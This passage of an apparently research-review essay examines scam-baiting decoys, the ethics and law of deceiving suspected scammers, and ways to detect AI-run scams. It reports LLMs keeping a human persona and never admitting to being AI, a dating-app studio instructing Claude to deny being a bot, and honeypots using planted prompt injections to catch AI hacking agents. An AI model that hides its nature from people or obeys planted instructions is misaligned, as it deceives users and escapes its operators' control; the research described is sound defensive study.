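The email experiments measured replies, which are easy to count. People who bait scammers by phone pursue a wider range of information. *Beyond the Prank* draws on interviews with 17 people who bait technical-support scammers, including one with more than a million followers. The researchers recruited through specialist forums, Reddit and personal introductions, and had to guard against people pretending to be baiters to collect the $30 payment. Of 146 applicants, 59 seemed qualified, but most of those never replied to the invitation or failed to turn up. Other baiters suggested that these people feared the researchers were scammers.

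About half of the participants had started without formal technical training. They learned from one another and shared tools, including ready-made virtual machines, which are simulated computers that a scammer can take over without reaching the baiter's real one. Scammers look for signs of a simulation, so baiters add browsing history, family photographs and a fake webcam. One baiter played the sounds of driving and walking to convince a scammer that the victim was going to buy gift cards, then pretended to be the shop assistant.

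Imitation banking websites with invented balances and transfers let baiters continue a conversation past the request for money, which is further than an email bot can go. Most of the 903 conversations that Eder collected ended when the scammer found that the bank details were wrong or lost patience waiting for a payment or form. Researchers who want to know what scammers do after a victim appears to pay will learn more from these baiters than from existing email data.

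The baiters collect bank accounts, cryptocurrency wallets, phone numbers and the session codes of remote-access programs. One reported getting 73 bank accounts from a single scammer. Another claimed to have used background noise to locate a group of London scammers almost to the neighbourhood. These results are self-reported, and people who agree to be interviewed may be prouder of their work than most. The interviews are good evidence of which techniques exist, but not of how often they succeed.

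### Who ends up in the transcripts

A study can give scammers several ways to make contact and still collect most of its conversations through one. Eder's decoy was on Instagram as well as email, but only 35 scammers approached it there, and 869 of the 903 conversations took place at least partly by email. Only 535 had more than two messages.

Eder, whose work the Taiwanese company Gogolook funded, also tested how much the source of the data matters. Chen and colleagues had released 658 conversations between scammers and human baiters, with more than 37,000 messages. Eder trained simple classifiers to tell scam conversations from ordinary email, using only the scammers' side of each scam conversation. A classifier trained on Eder's data caught 91% of the scams in Chen and colleagues' collection. The same kind of classifier trained on their collection caught only 55% of the scams in Eder's.

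The features that the classifiers relied on suggest a reason. They included "beneficiary", "payment" and "bitcoin" for Eder's data, and "mr" and "bless" for the older collection. Scammers may have changed their style over the years, or humans may have published the conversations that they found most entertaining. Either way, a finding about how scammers write in one collection may not hold in another.

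More data exist now than when these experiments began, but only some are public. Chen, Wang and Edwards (2023) reported in slides for *Active Countermeasures for Email Fraud* that their public collection contained 723 automated conversations, with about 5,000 messages. Eder shares data with researchers on request, but the messages that Siadati and colleagues analysed remain confidential.

It is also unclear how many people the data describe. In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues had two servers write to the same 374 working addresses. Of the 92 scammers who answered at least one server, 27 talked to both at once. The researchers also note that one scammer often plays several characters, such as a lawyer's client and then a bank manager with another address. There may therefore be fewer people than addresses, and the 466 engagements with a disclosure may contain far fewer than 466 different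 accounts. Statistical tests that treat each conversation as independent will overstate how certain the results are.

A scammer's silence is poor evidence that the address is no longer in use or that the scammer has spotted the decoy. In the two-server experiment, 35 of the 62 scammers who answered one server ignored the other, although both servers had replied to the same scam email.

The end of a study cuts some conversations short. Bajaj and Edwards stopped replying after 28 days, and scammers sent another 56 messages over the following week. Robinson and Edwards kept opening new conversations until near the end of their month, so some had little time to develop. Average conversation lengths are therefore too low. Comparisons between randomly assigned groups are less affected, since all groups have the same deadline.

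Some measurements also depend on who does the labelling. Software can recognise an account number by its format, but identifying a type of scam or a persuasion tactic requires judgement. The classifier that Chen and colleagues used to choose stock replies agreed with human labels for 66% of test emails when there were eleven types of scam, and for 80% when they merged these into five. Modern LLMs can probably do better, but the finding that scammers tried to be liked in 95.7% of CHATTERBOX's conversations still depends on what an LLM counted as such an attempt. Because this label fits nearly every conversation, it is also of little use for studying how scammers differ.

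Human labels have problems too. The two people who coded the interviews for *Beyond the Prank* reached a high agreement score of 0.84, where 1 is perfect. But the score covers only passages that both coders chose to label, which the researchers acknowledge inflates it.

Even if a list of scam addresses is correct, it does not show who wrote a particular reply. Somebody used the address for fraud, but the reply might come from a different member of the group, a worker under coercion or a program. In Siadati and colleagues' data, 12% of scammers' replies arrived within a minute, which suggests that at least some were automatic. The researchers do not mention removing autoresponders. They also count a disclosure when a message contains account details, whether or not the account exists.

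### From disclosed accounts to prevented losses

Getting a scammer to disclose an account protects people only if a bank or the police act on it before the next victim pays. None of these email studies tracked whether this happened. Siadati and colleagues say the platform's findings were shared with the authorities and with financial institutions, including through FS-ISAC, an industry body for exchanging information about threats. They do not say how many accounts the banks closed, or how many they already knew about.

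The baiters in *Beyond the Prank* describe mixed results from reporting scams to banks. Some have contacts in banks' anti-money-laundering departments and say that banks can freeze accounts quickly, but one who phoned a bank with account details was told, "I don't know what to do with this." In a case from outside the interviews, a baiter reported more than 260 fraudulent numbers to a phone company, which attributed the calls to faked caller IDs and referred the baiter to the regulator. Participants say that scammers often use a phone number for less than a day, while a legal order to a bank can take weeks or months. The researchers cite publicly reported investigations in which baiters helped the police, but say that the wider effect of scam-baiting is hard to quantify.

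Companies' totals don't fill this gap. Apate's total of 17 years of scammers' time wasted comes to about 149,000 hours, roughly what 75 people work in a year at 2,000 hours each. Neither that total nor its count of 2.5 million conversations shows how many different scammers took part, how many of them were programs, or whether the scammers worked longer to make up the lost time. The totals also don't show how many of the accounts the bots collected were genuine and new to the banks.

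A bank that receives such information could answer much of this from its own records. For each disclosed account, it could check whether its systems had already flagged the account and how much money customers had sent there. To measure prevented losses, it could introduce the new warnings to groups of customers in random order and compare the losses of groups that have the warnings with those of groups still waiting. It would have to count losses through every account, because a scammer who loses one mule account may switch to another.

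## What justifies deceiving a suspected scammer for research?

Researchers who run decoys lie to people who have not agreed to take part in a study. CHATTERBOX's personas gave false names and jobs and sent photographs of people who do not exist. Spokoyny and colleagues admit to deceiving scammers "at least via omission", which is a mild description of a program that told one of them "I'm a software engineer". The case for doing this anyway rests on five premises:

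1. The counterparty made the first deceptive approach.
2. The counterparty is very probably a scammer.
3. The study exposes the counterparty to little risk.
4. The knowledge gained protects victims.
5. No honest method would yield that knowledge.

No single premise justifies the deception. A person does not agree to take part in research by lying first, and the lack of an honest method does not excuse deception if the findings are useless. Together, the premises make a good case for some of these studies and a weak one for others.

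### How well the premises hold

The claim that the scammer lied first is strongest when the decoy waits to be contacted. Someone who befriends a stranger under a false name to take their savings has little ground to object that the stranger is also invented. When the decoy writes first, the claim holds only indirectly. The email platform, for example, wrote to addresses that had already sent scam emails, but not to its personas. Yao and colleagues could not rely on the claim at all when they wrote to Telegram sellers whom no victim had reported.

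How sure researchers can be that a contact is a scammer depends on where they found it. Siadati and colleagues are highly confident that their email addresses belonged to scammers. Lists of phone numbers are less reliable, because scammers can fake the number a call appears to come from. According to *Beyond the Prank*, scammers have faked calls from scam-baiters' leaked numbers, and the baiters then received unwanted calls from victims and other baiters. On a social network, the first message may be only a compliment, which is little evidence of a scam. Even if CHATTERBOX's reviewers were right about 99% of the 568 accounts engaged, the study would still have deceived five or six innocent people.

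The risk to the scammer depends mostly on what happens to the data. Spokoyny and colleagues did not try to identify any particular scammer, and they argue that the direct result of their work "should not lead to any tangible injury". Yet they also hope that such data will help others trace scams to particular groups and shut down their payment accounts. This intended harm is easy to defend if the account holder was stealing, but it requires better evidence of guilt than publishing anonymous transcripts does.

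The findings plausibly protect victims, but none of the email studies tracked what banks did with the accounts. Publishing the findings also has a drawback, since scammers can read a paper that explains how decoys behave. One participant in *Beyond the Prank* points out that scammers can already watch baiters' videos on YouTube.

Researchers can learn a good deal about scams without lying to anyone. Victims can donate their messages, and former scam workers can give interviews. Spokoyny and colleagues cite a study that traced cryptocurrency wallets and estimated losses to pig butchering at $75 billion between 2020 and 2024. But none of these methods would reveal which mule account a scammer is using this week, or how they would treat a warier victim. Deception is easiest to defend when researchers need that kind of information. Donated messages might work nearly as well as deception for a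 general account of how romance scammers build trust.

### What an ethics board examines

American universities have boards that review research on people under the Common Rule, a set of federal regulations. The rule is based on the Belmont Report of 1979, which set out three principles. Respect for persons normally requires informed consent. Beneficence requires researchers to weigh harms against benefits, and justice requires them to distribute the burdens and benefits of research fairly. According to *Four principles*, a chapter of the textbook *Bit by Bit*, the US government commissioned a successor after ethical failures by computer security researchers. *The Menlo Report* (Dittrich, Kenneally and colleagues, 2012) restates the three principles for computing research and adds a fourth, respect for law and the public interest.

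The Common Rule's definition of a human subject includes any living person about whom a researcher obtains data by interacting with them. Scammers therefore count. A board can waive their consent on four conditions:

- The research involves no more than minimal risk to the subjects.
- The waiver will not harm their rights or welfare.
- The research would be impracticable without it.
- The researchers will give subjects further information afterwards, whenever appropriate.

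Spokoyny and colleagues asked their board to waive consent and approve the deception. The board agreed to both and concluded that the risk was minimal with the controls in place, which included the checkpoints in the conversation and the removal of phone numbers and account names from the transcripts. The impracticability condition is easy to meet, since few scammers would keep writing to someone who had sent them a consent form. Whether the risk was minimal is harder to assess, because the board could not know who was writing the messages.

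Researchers who deceive people normally owe them an explanation afterwards, known as debriefing. The University of Antwerp's guidance requires debriefing and says participants should then be able to withdraw their data. The American Psychological Association's ethics code has a similar rule, and allows deception only if no effective alternative is feasible.

Much research deception is milder than scam-baiting. For *Beyond the Prank*, the researchers told baiters that the interviews were about scam-baiting in general and hid their interest in technical-support scams, so that impostors could not tailor their answers. The participants still gave signed consent.

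Debriefing a scammer would reveal that the persona was false and make other personas easier to spot. It could also endanger staff, because scammers have taken revenge on baiters by reporting false emergencies to send police to the baiters' homes. *The Menlo Report* notes that researchers who study crime relatively often ask to waive both consent and debriefing. Spokoyny and colleagues do not mention debriefing in their ethics statement.

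A review board's approval is some reassurance, but *The Menlo Report* warns that boards with little technical expertise may wrongly exempt risky computing research from full review. A company that runs decoys without federal funding may not need a board's approval. Siadati and colleagues name no board, but they say the company behind the email platform complied with US law and industry best practice.

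### Strangers, captives and mules

Early in a conversation, people who write to strangers because they are lonely are the easiest to mistake for romance scammers. They may also be the most hurt to learn that their new friend was a program. CHATTERBOX stops replying to such people without explanation, which keeps the deception short but leaves them wondering what went wrong.

Explaining the deception would be more respectful, but it would expose the decoy if the reviewer had mistaken a scammer for an innocent person. *The Menlo Report* also describes an argument for staying silent, that some subjects suffer more from learning about the deception than from the malicious act being studied. A reasonable compromise would be to give an ordinary excuse, delete the transcript and explain after retiring the persona.

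Wrong-number texts are a simpler case. Some scammers fake them, so researchers can't tell from the first text whether the mistake is real. If the decoy replies that the sender has the wrong number, an honest sender will probably apologise and stop texting, while a scammer will try to keep talking.

CHATTERBOX's decoys also deceive people who never write to them. Ordinary users may follow a persona or see what it reposts, and the social networks host accounts for people who do not exist. Spokoyny and colleagues name scammers and their victims as the main stakeholders, but researchers following *The Menlo Report* would also consider platform owners and other users. The harm to each is slight, though it grows with the number of decoys.

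Deception is harder to justify when the suspected scammer is a worker whom traffickers hold in a scam compound. UNICRI's *Progress Without Compass* (2026), a report from the UN's crime and justice research institute, calls the trafficking of people into scam centres a particular concern worldwide. Spokoyny and colleagues acknowledge the forced labour behind pig butchering, but leave it out of their ethics statement. It weakens their argument considerably, because it matters much less that the scammer lied first if someone forced them to lie. The Belmont principle of respect for persons also gives extra protection to people with diminished autonomy.

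If managers punish workers who bring in too little money, a decoy that occupies a captive worker for a month could get that worker hurt. The main counter-argument is that the worker would otherwise have spent the time defrauding someone else, who could lose their savings. Real targets also refuse to pay, so one more failure may make little difference to the worker. These arguments are a fair defence of a limited study, but a weaker defence of a system that aims to waste as much time as possible, because that system is intended to make the worker fail.

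Researchers can reduce the risk by ending each conversation once they have what they need, and by never taunting the scammer. They also need a plan in case the scammer is a captive and asks for help. *The Menlo Report* recommends preparing a list of contacts to notify when something goes wrong, and this list could include an anti-trafficking organisation. A strict rule against identifying anyone would hinder a rescue, so it should allow an exception.

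The owner of a mule account may be innocent too. Some mules are victims of romance scams who think they are receiving money for a partner. A scammer who suspects a trap could also supply a stranger's account number. If a bank freezes the account based on one transcript, its owner may be unable to pay the rent. Removing names from the published data does not prevent this, because the bank needs the real account number. Researchers should therefore pass the number on as a lead for the bank to check against its own records.

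Finally, a decoy may resemble a real person. CHATTERBOX uses common names, which many real people share, but this makes it hard to single out any one person. Invented details can be riskier. One baiter in *Beyond the Prank* gives each persona a made-up Social Security number and card numbers, any of which might belong to somebody. Another checks that the persona's address is not linked to a real person. The address matters most, because a scammer who wants revenge might send the police there.

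### Vigilantism and entertainment

Critics often describe scam-baiting as vigilantism. The philosopher Sorell considers this charge in *Scambaiting on the Spectrum of Digilantism* (2019), where he defines digilantism as punishing supposed wrongdoers by exposing them online. One example is paedophile hunting, in which private citizens usually pose as children online to catch adults who approach them. Hill, McLeod and Tanyi's *Entrapment and 'Paedophile Hunters'* describes an Englishman who killed himself in 2015 after hunters exposed him on Facebook. It also describes online lists of "offenders" that include people who had been cleared.

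Sorell thinks scam-baiting is usually much less harmful, because baiters typically just draw scammers into long, pointless email exchanges. He concludes that some digilantism is morally permissible, but accepts that baiters sometimes go too far. CHATTERBOX hardly counts as digilantism by his definition, because its operators don't expose or punish anyone. A firm that gives account numbers to a bank is more like a witness reporting a crime than like a vigilante, as long as it lets the bank decide what to do.

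The charge of humiliation is stronger against hobbyists. GASA's *Ethical Scam Baiting as an Intelligence Tool*, a practitioner's account, describes baiters who scored points for what they got scammers to do, and baits that drew in innocent third parties. Most of the larger communities responded by adopting ethical rules, but other groups had none. *Navigating the Shadows of Cyber Vigilantism* (Berney, Ondrus and Holzer, 2024) also found practices ranging from harmless time-wasting to illegal hacking.

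The interviews in *Beyond the Prank* show a similar range of attitudes. One baiter tells scammers at the end of a call that he has been baiting them for an hour or two, and enjoys hearing "the deflation". He sees no ethical problem because "these people are thieves, simple". Another quietly ends contact after getting the information. Members of one forum remove legitimate numbers from its lists to avoid baiting innocent people.

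Some critics reject scam-baiting altogether. The SCARS Institute, a support group for scam victims, listed it among "false solutions" in its *SCARS Position Statement Against Scambaiting* (2021) and complained that academic studies had given it publicity. TNW's *'Scambaiting' is racist and dangerous, so let's stop celebrating it* argues that it may do more harm than good, but also cites an estimate that 96% of frauds reported to Britain's Action Fraud go unsolved. Baiters reply that somebody has to act when the police cannot, which is a reason to collect evidence but not to humiliate anyone.

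Researchers don't need an audience, so they can avoid the worst of this by not publishing recordings for people to laugh at. The charge of racism requires more care. *The Menlo Report*'s principle of justice rules out targeting people arbitrarily by race or national origin, so a study should select scammers by what they have done rather than by accent or country code.

Companies that fight back against attackers call it active defence. Siadati and colleagues credit *The Enterprise Strikes Back*, by Lundie, Lindke and colleagues, with stressing that active defence needs clear boundaries, privacy and transparency, and must avoid entrapment. But the paper's main proposal is aggressive. It describes a "HackBot", built on an LLM, that would find an attacker's psychological vulnerabilities and use them to strike back. A guest article on Tripwire's blog lists ten vulnerabilities from the paper,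 including impulsivity, cognitive overload and paraphilias (unusual sexual interests).

A HackBot would need a much stronger justification than CHATTERBOX. The risk to the attacker is no longer small when a program is designed to exploit their compulsions, and if the attacker is a captive in a scam compound, the program is manipulating another victim. A HackBot would also produce poor evidence of how scammers normally behave.

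### Entrapment

A decoy that pushes too hard may cause the crime it records. Hill and colleagues define entrapment by five conditions. Someone plans for a target to act, the act is criminal, immoral or embarrassing, and the planner brings it about by asking, persuading or inciting. The planner also intends that evidence will link the act to the target, and that someone will be able to prosecute or expose the target for it. An innocuous fake profile is not entrapment because it only presents an opportunity. A paedophile hunter who is the first to mention sex or suggest a meeting is engaging in entrapment.

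By this definition, CHATTERBOX does not entrap scammers, since its operators do not intend to prosecute or expose anyone. The email platform comes closer to entrapment because it passes its findings to the authorities. Its personas also ask outright for a bank account, which reveals who would receive the money, but the scammer had usually proposed the fraud before the personas first wrote.

Entrapment law mainly limits the state. In the United States, entrapment is a complete defence to a criminal charge, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *Entrapment*, an archived guide for prosecutors, describes its two elements. Government agents must have induced the crime, and the defendant must not have been predisposed to commit it. Neither deceit alone nor simply asking someone to commit a crime counts as inducement, but persuasion can, as can pleas based on need, sympathy or friendship. Predisposition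 is the more important element, and a suspect may show it by readily taking the opportunity to commit the crime.

Entrapment is not a defence in English law, but a judge can halt a prosecution because of it. Police may offer an "unexceptional opportunity" to commit a crime, meaning one that an ordinary member of the public might offer. For example, officers investigating thefts from vehicles in Essex left a van open with cartons of cigarettes in view, and arrested the people who took them. It would have been an abuse of power if the officers had done this without any reason to suspect thefts in the area.

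In *R v TL* (2018), the Court of Appeal considered whether the same limits apply to private citizens. A member of a group called Predator Hunters had posed as a 14-year-old girl, and prosecutors charged a man with attempting to meet her for sex. The trial judge halted the case, reasoning that citizens who act like an internet police force should follow the rules for police. The Court of Appeal reversed the decision. According to a summary by the barristers' chambers 6KBW (2018), the test for a private person is essentially whether their conduct would compromise the court's integrity. Hill and colleagues object to treating police and private citizens differently, because the way evidence is gathered can make a trial unfair no matter who gathers it.

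A university researcher is therefore unlikely to entrap anyone in the legal sense, unless they are working for the police. The distinction between offering an opportunity and inducing a crime is still useful in designing a study. With a passive decoy, the scammer chooses the target and proposes the fraud. With an outbound decoy, the researcher chooses whom to contact, and so needs good prior evidence that the person is a scammer, such as an address that has already sent scam emails. Either kind of decoy can still cross into inducement later in the exchange. For example, a persona who pleads with a hesitant stranger to help her get rich is using the sort of appeal that American courts treat as inducement.

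### Recording, personal data and impersonation

US federal law generally lets people record conversations they take part in, unless they do it to commit a crime or civil wrong. California requires everyone's consent to record a confidential call, so a decoy that records phone calls carries more legal risk there than one that only saves emails.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation covers information about any identifiable person, including a scammer's phone number. Article 13 requires anyone who collects such data directly from a person to tell them who is collecting it and why. It has no exception for covert research, although national law can provide one. Article 10 restricts the use of data about criminal offences. A European team would therefore need legal advice before copying CHATTERBOX.

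Laws against impersonation mostly protect real people. California's law on online impersonation, for instance, applies to someone who credibly poses as an actual person to harm, intimidate, threaten or defraud. It doesn't cover a wholly invented persona, which is another reason to check that the persona's name, face and address don't belong to a real person. An ethics board cannot waive these laws. *The Menlo Report* warns that researchers may still be liable under a privacy statute that requires consent, even if their board has excused them from seeking it.

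## Can a decoy tell that an AI is on the other side?

A researcher who wants to know how scammers use AI has to know which conversations involve it. The decoy receives only messages and the times they arrive, so the researcher has to infer whether an AI wrote them. The method of inference can bias the results. For example, if researchers label conversations as "AI" partly because they move quickly, that labelling could produce a finding that AI-run scams ask for money sooner than human ones.

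### Who writes the messages

Scams that use AI to very different degrees could produce the same friendly message. A person may write the messages and have an LLM translate or polish them, or may paste in the victim's words and send whatever the LLM suggests. An LLM may also hold the conversation itself, with a person stepping in at difficult moments or, in a fully automated scam, not at all.

The best evidence of which arrangements scammers use comes from people who have worked in scam compounds. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 insiders and five victims. Most of the insiders were low-level workers whom traffickers had forced into the job, but 30 were more senior, including managers, money launderers and AI specialists. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards reported using ChatGPT every day. They copied text in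 and out of it to translate messages, adjust their tone or draft replies from the chat history. Fewer than 35% described trials of further automation, such as one worker using an LLM to answer several victims at once. No interviewee reported an LLM running the trust-building stage, or a whole scam, alone.

Gressel and colleagues' figure that 87% of scam labour consists of systematised conversation comes from one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, where that share of staff found victims and built trust by following playbooks. An LLM might take over this work, but AI was not yet doing all of it. Once a victim trusted the worker, a senior specialist took over and handled the money. Gressel and colleagues expect this last stage to stay human even if syndicates automate the rest. A decoy could then chat with an LLM for weeks before getting the mule account from a person, so researchers should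 label individual messages as well as whole conversations.

Insiders said that cost was the main obstacle to automation, because trafficked labour was cheaper than an LLM. LLMs may now be cheaper. *Cheap Date?* (Francis, Bright and Gallacher, 2026) found that, in a simulated online environment, safety features prevented the most advanced models from running romance scams, and very small models were not capable of running them. Mid-sized open models could run them for less than a tenth of the cost of human labour.

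Two cases from 2026 show how hard it is to tell these arrangements apart from outside. *Four days to make victims fall in love* (Kinetz, 2026), an Associated Press investigation, describes Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, who was trafficked to a scam centre in Myanmar. On a typical shift he chatted with more than 100 people across dozens of profiles, using software built with American AI models. According to records he smuggled out, he targeted some 50,000 people in a month. "Everyone is a robot there," he told the AP. A researcher judging by speed and volume might well have mistaken him for a bot.

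The other case involves a Chinese studio whose dating apps promised human users. According to CNA's *‘They did actually feel real’* (2026), three in four profiles were AI. The AI company Anthropic, whose model Claude wrote the messages, exposed the scheme in September. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic披露AI相亲骗局* (2026), a Chinese news article, reports that more than 4,700 AI personas chatted with at least 25,000 people in two weeks. Part-time workers stepped in when a user asked for a video call, a photograph or a follow on social media. The system also drafted three replies to each message for these workers to choose from.

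The case shows that a business can run such a hybrid at scale, but not how common such hybrids are. As 虎嗅网 points out in *Anthropic报告揭示AI冒充真人* (2026), Anthropic's report collects notable cases of misuse and is not a representative sample. Anthropic also had evidence a decoy could not obtain, including the studio's instructions that Claude never admit to being a bot.

### Would a victim notice?

The figures Gaetano reported, 46% for bots and 18% for humans, come from an experiment by Gressel and colleagues. They recruited 36 volunteers, mainly through a university. Four took part only in a pilot and ten withdrew, which left 22. Each volunteer chatted with two partners on WhatsApp for a week, at least 15 minutes a day with each, believing both were people. One partner was a person with six hours of training in scammers' methods, and the other was an LLM agent that ran mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.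 Both followed a seven-day plan based on scam playbooks but kept the friendship platonic. On the last day, each asked the volunteer to install a harmless app.

With 22 volunteers, those percentages fit ten people installing the LLM's app and four installing the human's. This is weaker evidence than it looks. Every volunteer was paired with both the LLM and a human, so the comparison depends on the people who installed only one of the apps. The difference would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level only if all four people who installed the human's app also installed the LLM's. The partners also recommended different kinds of app, the LLM a productivity app and the humans a puzzle app.

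The results on trust are firmer. Volunteers gave the LLM higher overall trust scores than the human partners (p = 0.007) and sent it most of their messages. But the human partners were beginners, so the experiment doesn't show that an LLM would earn more trust than an experienced scammer.

An ethics board approved the deception as minimal risk. The researchers screened volunteers for distress, reviewed the chats twice a day and allowed no links or media. Afterwards they explained the deception and offered to delete the volunteers' data. At least one volunteer evidently minded being deceived, and responded, "I can't believe my new friend wasn't real."

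Some volunteers briefly suspected that the LLM agent was an AI, usually because it seemed to know so much, but nearly all of them decided it was human. The agent waited minutes before replying, split up long messages, added typos and went offline overnight. When it forgot a volunteer's name, the volunteer accepted its apology for being forgetful.

Once the researchers revealed that one of the two partners was an LLM, 20 of the 22 volunteers correctly identified it. Gressel and colleagues attribute this to hindsight bias. But the question had also become much easier, because the volunteers could compare the two partners and knew that exactly one was a machine. The messages apparently contained clues. A researcher running a decoy rarely has such a pair to compare and doesn't know how many machines to expect.

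A decoy can't settle the question by asking outright. The researchers told three models of the time to keep up a human persona, then asked each model five direct questions, 20 times each. None of the 300 answers included an admission that the model was an AI.

They also tested harmful-content filters that AI companies offer to developers. An LLM wrote 250 week-long romance-scam dialogues that stopped before the financial exploitation began, and human experts reviewed 40% of them for realism. Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 98% of a comparison set of tax scams but only 2% of the romance scams. OpenAI's filter flagged 19% of the romance scams, but all for irrelevant reasons, such as mistaking affectionate teasing for harassment, so the researchers put the true detection rate at zero. Neither filter is meant to recognise AI-written text, so the test mainly shows what an AI company could miss by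 checking messages one at a time.

### Traces in scam-baiting data

There is little direct evidence from scam-baiting. In one CHATTERBOX conversation, a scammer sent a sentence in Chinese about liking sincere, meaningful communication, followed by a request to improve it that was almost certainly meant for an LLM. This shows that AI was involved, but it also suggests that a person was, because pasting text into the wrong window is a human mistake.

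Spokoyny and colleagues, who engaged 568 accounts, describe this as a single case, so it doesn't show how many of the scammers used LLMs. If what the insiders described is typical, many did without making such a slip. The decoys also received 13 audio files, four of which were AI-generated imitations of Elon Musk. The imitations show that scammers in two conversations used AI-made recordings, but not whether a person or an LLM wrote their messages.

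Message timing is also ambiguous. Scammers wrote little in the early morning and most between 2 p.m. and 6 p.m., which looks like a human working day. But the agent in the WhatsApp experiment also went quiet at night, and when a decoy replies influences when the scammer writes next. Very fast replies don't settle the question either, because an ordinary autoresponder can send them.

### Traps for AI hackers

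This problem is easier for researchers who study hacking, because the attacker has to send commands to a computer the researchers control. For *LLM Agent Honeypot* (2025), Reworr and Volkov set up deliberately vulnerable servers and planted prompt injections (text written to make an LLM follow instructions its user did not give) on them. They put these in places such as the welcome message, each with an instruction to enter an unusual command.

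An ordinary hacking bot would ignore the instruction. A person could follow it, but would need several seconds to read it and type. The researchers' own LLM agents typically responded within 1.7 seconds, so a visitor that followed the instruction that fast was probably an LLM. Speed alone would not have distinguished LLMs from ordinary bots, because most of those bots were just as fast.

In about three months, the servers recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts and eight potential AI agents. At least one of the eight often took more than ten seconds between commands, and Reworr and Volkov thought it was probably a person who had followed the planted instruction. By December 2025, the dashboard of Palisade Research's *LLM Agent Honeypot* showed 16,629,593 interactions and 14 potential agents, or less than one detection per million interactions. The 14 came from seven internet addresses, and three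 of them had also passed the timing test. The method misses any agent that ignores the planted instruction, and developers increasingly train models to ignore such instructions.

The fake services in *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) instead require the attacker to provide evidence to get what it wants. One offers passwords and keys for electricity substations, but a visitor must first name the LLM it is running on, then write a log entry, a risk assessment and a note on how to undo the change. Real companies require similar paperwork, so the request arouses little suspicion.

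The model name an agent gives is declared evidence, and agents gave at least one false name in 32% of runs, most often that of a retired model. The researchers therefore discard placeholders and commonly borrowed names, then accept the first name that remains. This rule identified the right model in 89% of runs, compared with 76% if they had accepted the first name given.

The writing is behavioural evidence, because models differ in their wording and in the details they include. The classifier breaks each text into strings of two to five characters and counts them, giving more weight to unusual strings. Averaging these counts over everything the agent wrote gives a list of numbers, *f*. The database holds a similar list, *T*, for each known model, and the average over all the sample texts is *μ*. The classifier picks the model with the highest value of

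cos(*f* − *μ*, *T* − *μ*)

This measures whether the agent's writing departs from the average in the same direction as that model's writing does.

The researchers tested 15 models on two services that collected both the declared name and the writing. The declared name alone identified the model correctly in about 90% of runs. The writing alone did so in 36% to 54%, far better than the 7% expected from guessing but not enough to rely on. Using the writing only when there was no acceptable name identified the model correctly in 90% to 92% of runs.

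A separate trap identifies the harness, the software that runs the model and carries out its commands. For instance, it leaves one request unanswered for 150 seconds and records when the harness times out, since time limits differ between harnesses. Using several such clues, the researchers picked the correct harness out of four in 92% of runs.

Declared evidence fails once an attacker prepares for it. When the researchers told six models to give a false name, the accuracy of identifying them by declared name fell from 95% to 8%, while the accuracy of identifying them by their writing fell only from 81% to 77%. The researchers suggest accepting a declared name only if that model is in their database, and otherwise relying on the writing. This rule was right in 79% of runs, but only because all three false names belonged to models outside the database. The rule would still misidentify an agent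 that claimed to be another model in the database.

In a comparison using five models, agents entered the true name in the required field in 14 of 15 runs, but revealed it in none of the 30 runs with a published prompt injection. They recognised the injection as an attack on them, and more than half of those whose reasoning the researchers examined then called the server a trap.

The 90% figure measures how often the method identifies the right model when the attacker is an LLM agent. Every attacker in these tests was one, so the tests don't show how often the method can tell an AI from a person. The classifier has no "human" option and would match a person's writing to whichever model it most resembled.

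### What carries over to a conversation

Scammers also want something from the decoy, so it can ask them for a written explanation first. A decoy posing as a nervous investor could reasonably ask how the scheme works in full and what happens if the price falls. The answer would give a classifier far more evidence than a week of good-morning messages.

People in an ordinary chat don't have to name the LLM they are using, so declared evidence, which Pasquini and colleagues relied on most, is largely unavailable. The writing is also harder to interpret, because workers edit what ChatGPT drafts and have ChatGPT polish what they write, so an LLM's style can appear in a message that a person composed. Chat messages are short, and a program can add typos to them. A scammer may use a model that the researchers have never sampled, or combine several. Timing helps little because a program can wait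 before it replies.

Gressel and colleagues suggest testing a suspicious partner with tasks that people do better than LLMs, such as certain counting or spatial puzzles. These tests may stop working as models improve. A more basic problem, seen in the dating apps, is that a request for proof can bring in a human worker, who would pass the test even though an LLM had written nearly everything before it. An odd puzzle could also reveal the decoy to a scammer who is watching for decoys.

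Mistakes can also do harm. An honest stranger who uses an LLM to translate may be hurt if accused of being a bot, and a scammer who is accused may leave. The worst mistake would be to classify a trafficked worker as a program, because the researchers might then see nothing wrong with keeping the conversation going for months and could dismiss a plea for help as part of the script.

### When most alarms are false

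If fully automated scammers are rare, most of even a good detector's flags will be wrong. Suppose a detector catches 90% of automated scammers and wrongly flags 5% of human ones. These rates are invented for illustration, and no published test shows that a decoy could achieve them. If 100 of 10,000 conversations are automated, the detector correctly flags 90 of them. It also wrongly flags 5% of the other 9,900, which is 495 conversations. Only 90 of its 585 flags are correct, or about 15%.

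In general, let *p* be the share of scammers that are automated, *s* the share of those that the detector catches, and *f* the share of humans that it wrongly flags. The share of flags that are right is then

*sp* / (*sp* + *f*(1 − *p*))

| Automated share of 10,000 conversations | Automated and flagged | Human and flagged | Flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 9 | about 500 | 2% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
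| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |

One remedy is to require two different signs, as Reworr and Volkov did with prompt injection and timing. If each sign had the same error rates as this detector and the errors were independent, about three-quarters of the flags would be right when 1% of scammers are automated. In chat, though, the errors would probably overlap, because a worker who pastes in ChatGPT's replies will write like an LLM and may also answer faster than anyone could type.

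Researchers can estimate how common automation is without knowing which flags are right. If *q* is the share of all conversations that the detector flags, then

*p* = (*q* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*)

With 585 flags in 10,000 conversations, *q* is 5.85% and the formula correctly gives 1%. But the estimate is sensitive to the detector's false-positive rate. If the detector actually flagged 5.85% of humans instead of 5%, the same 585 flags would be consistent with no automated scammers.

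To measure the false-alarm rate that precisely, researchers would need several thousand conversations with scammers they knew to be human. Archives from before ChatGPT would be unsuitable because human scammers now write with its help. AI companies could check a sample of scammers' messages against their own logs to identify the ones that came from their models. This check would miss messages from scammers who run open models on their own computers, which may be the cheapest way to automate a romance scam.

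## What happens when the other side screens for decoys?

Many scammers try to work out early whether a target is worth their time, because a week spent on a decoy earns them nothing and may expose a bank account. This screening determines which conversations last long enough for a researcher to learn much from them.

### Why it pays to be choosy

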